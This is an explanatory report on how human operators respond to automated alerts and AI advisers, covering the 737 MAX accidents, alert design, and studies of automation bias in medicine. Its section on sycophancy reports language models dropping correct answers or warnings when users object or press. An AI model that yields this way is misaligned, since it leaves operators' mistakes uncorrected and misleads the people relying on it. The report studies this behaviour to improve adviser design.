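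On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. Airspeed and altitude readings on the left disagreed with those on the right, setting off two more alerts. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs.

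A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight, and also had the shaking column and contradictory readings. After several automatic inputs, the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cut-out switches. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again, and the crew completed the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand. They worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser (the horizontal tail moving when it should not).

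On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS input. After the second, the crew apparently used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed electric trim working again, which suggests the crew had reconnected it. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

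The column shaker and MCAS also seemed to support each other, since both responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. But both were using the same bad angle-of-attack reading, so their agreement was no evidence that the reading was right. Boeing had meant the aircraft to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It acknowledged in 2019 that a software error had left this alert working only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither of the crashed aircraft had.

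### What the certification tests left out

Boeing had tested unintended MCAS action in a simulator and rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The test moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots faced the nose-down movement without the shaking column or the disagreement alerts. The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with the three flights.

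| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise unintended movement of the tail | No crew immediately began the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first input |
| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force on the column | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first input, and the Lion Air crew did not fully counter the last ones |
| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The earlier Lion Air crew used it after several inputs, and the Ethiopian crew apparently reversed its main step |

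The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could recover, and is the best evidence for those who hold the pilots partly responsible. But Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary crews responding promptly and correctly, and three crews responded in three different ways. In remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that real pilots had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time".

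The NTSB based these findings on preliminary data because the accident investigations were still open. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could produce, and have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It should notify foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set design standards for systems that diagnose a failure and direct pilots to the most urgent action, and then require such systems.

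### What has changed since

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required a working alert for sensor disagreement, revised checklists and simulator training. European regulators followed in January 2021 and allowed crews to stop a false stall warning from the column shaker by pulling the shaker's circuit breaker.

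These changes remove the dangerous action but not the burst of alerts. One bad sensor can still shake the control column and make the displayed airspeeds disagree. In December 2020, Congress ordered a review of the pilot responses assumed in certification and set a deadline after which new airliner designs would need a modern system for ranking alerts. Two years later it exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX from the deadline, but in return required the whole MAX fleet to have a third estimate of the angle of attack, calculated from other data, and a way to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. Aircraft already in service must have both within three years after the FAA certifies the 737 MAX 10.

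The law therefore covers part of what the NTSB wanted. A third estimate helps identify the bad sensor, and an off switch removes a distraction, but neither gives the pilot a single diagnosis that explains all the alerts.

### Voting, cross-checks and diagnosis

If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but a computer can't tell which from the readings alone. With three, it can ignore the reading that differs from the other two. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors will fail on about three flights in a million. But if 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from something that disables all three, such as ice or a maintenance error, all three will fail together on about 50 flights in a million. A fourth sensor of the same type would barely help, because the same problem would usually disable it too.

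Voting among sensors can make a computer reject the only correct reading. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle as it climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers accepted the two readings that agreed and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later disabled the automatic nose-down function by switching off part of its data supply.

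A cross-check against a different kind of measurement protects better against shared faults. If a heart monitor and a fingertip sensor disagree, for example, a nurse can feel the patient's pulse. But the check has to be independent. The Lion Air first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed. Controllers' screens normally show the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, so that altitude may repeat an onboard error. Radar measures speed separately, but it gives speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed when there is wind.

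Cross-checks also need a threshold for disagreement. If designers set it too low, harmless differences will disable useful functions, and if they set it too high, a slowly drifting sensor will go unnoticed. Switching a function off when its sensors disagree, as now happens with MCAS, is safe only if the operator can manage without it.

Integrated diagnosis means searching for one cause that would explain all the alerts. With it, the Lion Air crew might have seen a report of a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor and an instruction to disconnect the trim. Dorneich and colleagues write that the Lockheed L-1011 had almost 800 visual alerting functions, and that later displays solved this problem for the aircraft's own systems by combining engine and system warnings. They tried to extend the idea to terrain, traffic and weather in a simulator study, but nine pilots in six scenarios are too few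 to show how it would perform in rare emergencies.

A single diagnosis may be wrong, and if it is presented as certain, it can hide conflicting evidence that separate alerts would have shown the operator. Diagnosis is also least reliable for combinations of faults that its designers did not foresee, and a fault in the diagnostic computer can affect every alert. Crews therefore still need access to the original readings.

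### A safe action whichever alert is right

Sometimes the operator can act safely without deciding which system to believe. If one gauge shows that a chemical tank is nearly full and another shows that it is nearly empty, she can stop both filling and draining it while someone checks the level. This may stop production for an hour, but it prevents both an overflow and a pump running dry.

Pilots have a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings, which can set off stall and overspeed warnings at the same time. They set a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely. On the 737 with its flaps up, the initial settings are 4 degrees above the horizon and 75 percent fan speed. Because the procedure does not use airspeed, it still works when one fault affects every airspeed probe, as ice did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

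A fallback procedure works only if the crew recognises the situation and can hold the settings. On the 737 MAX, the airspeed procedure alone would not have stopped MCAS from moving the tail, so crews also needed the cut-out switches. A fallback must therefore deal with what the automation is doing as well as what it is displaying, and crews need to practise it with all the accompanying alerts. In some conflicts, no action is safe whichever alert is right. If an aircraft is just above rising ground with traffic directly overhead, for example, flying level will not avoid both, and the crew depends on a priority order set beforehand.

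## How an automated adviser should state its case

An operator can use her authority to reject alerts well only if she can tell when an alert is likely to be wrong. She can judge almost nothing from a buzzer and a red light. The table uses an invented pump alert to show what she needs to know.

| What she needs to know | Example | How it helps her |
|---|---|---|
| What the adviser detected | The bearing on pump 3 is at 94°C and warming by 2°C a minute | She can compare it with what she sees and hears |
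| The evidence | Both temperature sensors agree, but vibration is normal | She can look for a faulty sensor or a missing fact |
| How sure the adviser is | 7 in 10 alerts like this were real faults | She can judge how much contrary evidence would justify an override |
| What it recommends | Switch to pump 4 | She can act at once if she agrees |
| How long she has | About 8 minutes until the bearing reaches its 110°C limit | She can decide whether to check first |

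The adviser should state its confidence as its positive predictive value, taken from the organisation's own records, rather than its overall accuracy. The time left determines how much of the other information the operator can use. An operator with eight minutes can send someone to inspect a pump, but one with 20 seconds can take in only a few words.

### Status or command

A status display describes the situation, such as "traffic ahead, 300 feet below, climbing". A command display gives an instruction, such as "climb". The operator can follow a command faster, but a status display gives her a better chance of noticing that the adviser is wrong.

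Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) compared status displays, which report a problem, with command displays, which recommend a response, in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with a status display, a command display or no aid. Accurate information from either display improved performance. Inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greater with commands. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

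Commands are better when the operator has only seconds to act, provided the adviser is reliable and the right response is known. They are also better when two crews must coordinate their manoeuvres, as with TCAS. Status information is better when the operator has time to think and may know something the adviser does not. Designers can display both, but the status information may lead the operator to reject a correct command.

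### Why pilots did not follow the alert

*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes a simulator experiment in which airline pilots flew approaches to closely spaced runways in cloud while another aircraft strayed towards them. Pilots have very little time to react in this situation. When a modified version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS displayed an escape manoeuvre, they failed to reach the commanded vertical speed in 40 percent of cases, and those cases led to more near misses.

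Pilots who did not follow the command turned away from the other aircraft more often than those who did, perhaps because they thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary. All the pilots liked a marker showing where the other aircraft should be, but they followed fewer commands and had more near misses when the traffic displays were more detailed.

A second experiment looked at how people decide without an alert. Nineteen participants, only two of them airline crew, pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them. On average they reacted when it was about 1,350 feet to the side, whether it was approaching quickly or slowly, whereas TCAS estimates the time left before a collision. A fast intruder could close that gap by 200 feet per second, and in the fast scenarios 42 percent of reactions came too late for any of six escape manoeuvres to work. Displaying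 the intruder's heading or projected path did not change how people decided.

A pilot who checks a correct alert against a distance rule may therefore conclude that it is premature. In a companion paper, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman add other reasons for checking. Pilots may doubt that the system works, believe they have information it lacks, or trust their own judgement more. Pritchett and Hansman cite a survey in which pilots deliberately disregarded about a quarter of TCAS commands, sometimes because they could see the other aircraft or had heard its crew's intentions on the radio. Checking also delays the response when the pilot ends up complying.

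Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether people would agree more with an alert if they could see its criterion. They compared two criteria. Under the first, the alert sounded when an aircraft entered a fixed strip between the two approach paths, which is close to the rule people use on their own. The second, developed at MIT, used the probability of a collision, calculated from the intruding aircraft's position, heading, bank and speed. It gave fewer false alarms and fewer late alerts, but its danger zone changed shape every second. The traffic map displayed the strip, the MIT zone or neither.

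The 12 participants, none of them airline crew, tended to react closest to the alert when the map displayed the criterion behind it. The improvement was statistically clear for the strip but not for the MIT criterion. Pritchett reports clearer results from 45 participants in a summary of later research for NASA. They reacted closest to the MIT criterion when both the map and the alert used it, and furthest from it when the alert used it but the map displayed the strip.

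Pritchett cautions that the MIT zone may have made people react earlier in general. Both experiments also measured when people reacted, not whether they would have flown a commanded manoeuvre. They still support the practical rule that a display should not draw a familiar boundary that contradicts a better alert.

### Whether more agreement is better

In the smaller experiment, displaying the strip also brought people's reactions closer to its alerts, even though the strip was the poorer criterion. Greater agreement alone therefore does not show that a display improves decisions.

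Suppose an alarm gives 100 true alerts and 400 false ones. With the old display, an operator acts on 70 percent of the true alerts and 20 percent of the false ones. With a new display, she acts on 85 percent and 40 percent. Her overall agreement with the alarm rises from 30 to 49 percent, but her ability to tell true alerts from false ones falls slightly, from a d′ of 1.37 to 1.29. She catches 15 more events and takes 80 more needless actions, so the new display is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a needless action. An organisation testing a display should therefore measure agreement with true and false alerts separately.

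Pritchett and Hansman considered making commands mandatory, but pilots could not then correct the system's mistakes. They preferred to display the alert's criterion so that pilots could make an informed choice. This works only if pilots can understand the criterion quickly, and they suggest that complex systems may see limited use because they are hard to explain. A language model's reasons are even harder to show in a simple display, such as a line on a map.

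### Alerts that show how likely they are

An automated adviser can show how likely an alert is to be true. A likelihood alarm has more than one threshold, so weak evidence triggers a mild warning and strong evidence triggers a full alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. In their experiment, participants did a tracking task while watching four displayed numbers for a signal. The likelihood alarm helped them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload, but only four people took part.

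Later experiments in Berlin measured how people respond to each level of alert. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while deciding which containers to repair, and could not check whether an alert was true. The study compared three alarm systems, which were equally sensitive and each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

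| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| Three levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, while the number of missed faults did not clearly change. About six of the 34 yellow alerts in the three-level system were true. Because students lost the same number of points for either error, they had good reason to ignore these alerts. If they had lost more than about five times as many points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, they should have acted on every yellow alert. An operator therefore needs to know what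 to do at each level as well as how likely the alert is to be true.

The students may also have treated yellow as green, which would turn three levels into a single alarm with a higher threshold. When the same laboratory later gave some students an alarm of that kind, they missed fewer faults than students with any of the other systems, because they acted on almost every alert. Extra levels may therefore be most useful where designers cannot accept the misses that come with a higher threshold.

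Many operators can check an alert before acting, and telling them how likely it is to be right then mainly saves time. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, let some of their 60 participants inspect the underlying data. Those with an ordinary alarm checked 92 percent of the alerts. Those with a two-level alarm checked 92 percent of the weak warnings but only 37 percent of the strong alarms. Both groups made about as many wrong decisions, but those with the two-level alarm got more of their other work done.

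### Explanations and stated confidence

An AI adviser's explanations often persuade people whether or not its advice is right. In *Does the whole exceed its parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain and made people more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

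Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The pump operator would probably gain more from a link to the sensor readings than from a fluent paragraph about bearings.

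An adviser can also help by saying when it is unsure. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with an AI's help. When the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers.

An adviser's stated doubt is useful only if it matches the adviser's real chance of being wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers could judge that chance from a model's wording. The study measured a model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and asked participants to read its explanation of each answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about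 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording, such as "I am somewhat sure", matched the model's confidence. In those cases, participants estimated more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers did not become more accurate. They seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed an answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

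An experienced operator with her own evidence might gain more from honest wording. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also old, and the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often people overestimate current models, but they show that readers cannot judge a model's confidence from its ordinary explanations.

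### An adviser that gives way

A language model can withdraw a correct warning because the operator objects. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It removes the main benefit of a second opinion, which is that the adviser's errors differ from the operator's. If a doctor wrongly dismisses a dose warning and the model then agrees with her, her mistake goes uncorrected and she may become more confident in it.

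*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an early experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46 percent of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent. Some reversals correct mistakes, so the reversal rate alone does not measure how much harm reversals do.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both kinds of reversal in four small open models. After the model answered each multiple-choice question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied the maximum length of the model's next reply, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives results for two of the models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and ARC, a set of science questions.

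| Model and test | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

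Qwen3-4B corrected many more mistakes when it had room to reason, but it still abandoned 11 percent of the correct MMLU answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence. The small losses in the table could be due to chance.

The same figures show how much an operator could learn from the model's response to her objection. Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no warnings had Qwen3-4B's rates on MMLU. With long replies, it would keep 86 percent of its true warnings and 57 percent of its false ones after she objected, so keeping a warning would multiply the odds that it was true by about 1.5. With short replies, it would multiply them by only 1.04. If the model withdrew every warning she objected to, she would learn nothing from its response.

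Whether reconsidering improves accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Reconsidering a challenged answer helps when the model's accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this threshold is 76 percent. Lee's simulated user challenged every answer, but a real operator chooses when to object, so a should be the model's accuracy in the cases the operator disputes.

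Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and, when an operator objects, corrects about 43% of its wrong answers but abandons about 13.6% of its right ones. If a knowledgeable operator objected to 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, the model would correct about 26 mistakes and lose about six right answers. If she objected to every answer, it would correct about 43 mistakes but lose about 122 right answers. An adviser should therefore give more weight to objections from operators whose past objections have usually proved right.

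Other recent results are less favourable. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging models without giving a reason made them abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Reply length might explain the difference from Lee's results, but nobody has yet tested the two methods side by side. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested adopted a user's wrong opinion more often over several rounds of conversation than in a single round.

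Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters and ran without their separate reasoning mode, so the rates may not apply to the much larger models organisations now use. An organisation should measure both kinds of reversal in its own adviser, using realistic objections and the reply length operators will get.

### Standing by a warning without taking control

Making an adviser less likely to change its answers is a poor remedy, because it will also keep the wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it hold its answers. In a test that gave the model no room to reason, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect when its replies were short.

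An adviser that keeps repeating a false warning wastes the operator's time and may teach her to ignore the adviser. For example, if it warns that a pump bearing is overheating and she reports that she checked the bearing by hand and found it cool, the adviser should treat her report as new evidence. If she only says she is sure the pump is fine, the adviser has no new reason to withdraw the warning.

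*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models resist insistence, distress and appeals to status while still changing their view when the user supplies relevant facts and leaving personal decisions to the user. The researchers tested eight widely used models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sent five messages and adapted to the replies. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first.

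The test probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. An AI model also did the scoring, and the scenarios concern everyday life, not alarms. The failures still show that current models have difficulty disagreeing politely while leaving the choice to the user.

An automated adviser can maintain its judgement without overriding the operator. If a doctor with authority over a prescription rejects a dose warning without giving a reason, the adviser can reply, "The dose is still too high for this patient's kidney function. I have recorded your decision." It then processes the order. It should override the doctor by blocking the order only if the hospital has given it that authority in advance. If she adds that the patient is on dialysis, the adviser should recalculate and say whether this changes its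 warning. It need not repeat an unchanged warning every time she opens the record, but it should warn her again if a new blood test shows that the danger has increased.

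## Preventing over-reliance on the adviser

An adviser can display its evidence and uncertainty, but neither helps if the operator never looks. Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks an adviser too rarely, and automation bias when she follows it despite contrary evidence available to her. If an adviser wrongly reports a failing pump bearing, a complacent operator orders the repair without opening the vibration record. An operator with automation bias may open the record, find the vibration normal and order the repair anyway.

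Both of these operators follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission and comes from too much compliance. An operator can also miss a real fault because the adviser gave no alert. This is an error of omission, and it comes from too much reliance.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, traced commission errors to their causes. Participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Each reading appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click, so the researchers knew which ones each participant had checked. In two earlier experiments of this kind, 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, but some had and still went wrong, either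 because they discounted the contradictory readings or because they looked at them without taking them in.

### Why operators stop checking

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh produced the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Their participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the gauges for malfunctions. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the variable routine caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 percent for those with the constant one. In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people in both conditions caught nearly all the malfunctions the routine missed.

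In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey drew on such results to build a general account of over-reliance. An operator with several tasks has to divide her attention, and she gives the least to the task that seems to need it least. As long as the adviser is right, she loses nothing by checking it less, so she tends to check it less and less. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of this process. They found that both affect experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

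Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed faults do not prove complacency. Even an operator who divides her attention perfectly will miss some faults, because she cannot look everywhere at once and should check a reliable source only occasionally. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people checked less often than they should have.

If an adviser is wrong in 1 of 200 cases and a two-minute check exposes 90 percent of its errors, an operator needs about 222 checks, or 7.4 hours, to catch one error. That is worth the time if an error gives a patient ten times the right dose, but not if it sends a parcel to the wrong depot. If the adviser were wrong in 1 of 20 cases, catching an error would take only about 44 minutes.

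The objection is sound, and it changed how researchers measure complacency. Manzey's laboratory now compares the readings people open with the readings they need, to determine whether their check was complete. This method doesn't measure whether a complete check was worth the time.

A rational wish to save effort explains infrequent checking better than it explains the results of Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999). They had 80 students fly a simple flight simulation, half of them with an aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The students knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65 percent of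 cases, although a glance at the gauges would have exposed the mistake. However, nothing serious depended on their answers, so some may have decided that even a glance was not worth the effort.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Radiologists can also be swayed by bad advice, even about images in front of them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate the suspiciousness of 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a real AI product and had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without it. The AI wrongly marked at least one harmless blood vessel in half of the scans.

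| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless vessels rated certainly normal, no AI | Same vessels, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience protected readers in both studies, but only partly in the first. The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice, because 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level, so its clean result for experts could be luck. In that study, false marks swayed inexperienced readers most, but the AI also helped them find every aneurysm, up from 69 percent without it.

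An adviser's failure to flag a problem can mislead operators as badly as a false alert. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The drop is large, though the researchers tested only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors.

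Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases with faulty advice. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

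Wrong advice can make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Not all of this harm is specific to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert.

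There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which of them had the chatbot's help. They did barely better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison would not reveal a physician who occasionally accepted a wrong assessment.

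### Whether skill fades

Over-reliance may also harm performance when the adviser is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI to point out polyps. After its introduction, the centres used the AI on some days but not others. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients they examined without AI afterwards.

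The study was not randomised, and several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking for polyps. They do this while withdrawing the instrument, and Zhou notes that the study did not record how long that took.

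After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they had found before its introduction. A loss of unaided skill cannot easily explain a low rate when the AI was on. Either the AI added little, or a change in patients or workload lowered detection rates both with and without it.

In a longer Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that detection without AI did not deteriorate, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study team included developers of the AI, and a single centre may not be typical. Together, the two studies justify monitoring for loss of skill but do not establish whether it has happened.

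### Signs that operators rely too much

The most direct sign of over-reliance is that operators accept wrong advice about as often as right advice. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, as is a high override rate. Comparing these two acceptance rates works best in cases where the operator first disagreed with the adviser, which requires a record of her judgment before she saw the advice.

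Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) kept such a record for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, then gave a final answer. The table covers cases in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

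| Physician's view of the model's sources | Adopted the model's right answer | Gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Overall, the physicians could tell good advice from bad, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. But when a source seemed to support the model, they followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. An organisation that looked only at the bottom row would miss this. The researchers told physicians to judge the sources separately from whether they believed the answer. But they did not vary the sources at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap between the rows. In addition, 23 cases is a small sample.

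Faster decisions are a weaker sign of over-reliance, because saving time is often the reason for buying the adviser. Kim and colleagues' most experienced readers took 23 percent less time with the AI, yet its false marks did not sway them. Speed is more worrying if operators decide just as quickly when the advice contradicts the raw data, since anyone who noticed the conflict would normally slow down.

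Software can also log whether operators open the raw data. If a diagnosis takes three readings to verify and most operators open none, they are accepting it on trust. The log cannot identify operators who open the readings without taking them in, so it can only supplement the comparison of right and wrong advice.

### Why telling people to be careful does little

Clinicians have followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. An operator who receives a general warning still doesn't know which advice is wrong, and she has no more time to find out. Most of her checks will find no error, so she soon has reason to doubt the warning.

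Longer training has not been enough either. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it clearly left the physicians vulnerable to over-reliance. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training people specifically about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This makes sense, since a trained person can question wrong advice but has no cue when the adviser fails to raise an alert.

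A warning about a particular case can do more to prevent over-reliance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations were wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The light would also mislead physicians whenever all the models made the same mistake.

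### Countermeasures and what they cost

The most obvious way to keep the adviser from shaping an operator's judgement is to ask her to record it first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it and two other methods in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait about 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. With these methods, people accepted wrong suggestions less often than when the AI's advice and explanation were simply displayed, but they still accepted some. The methods helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, and participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

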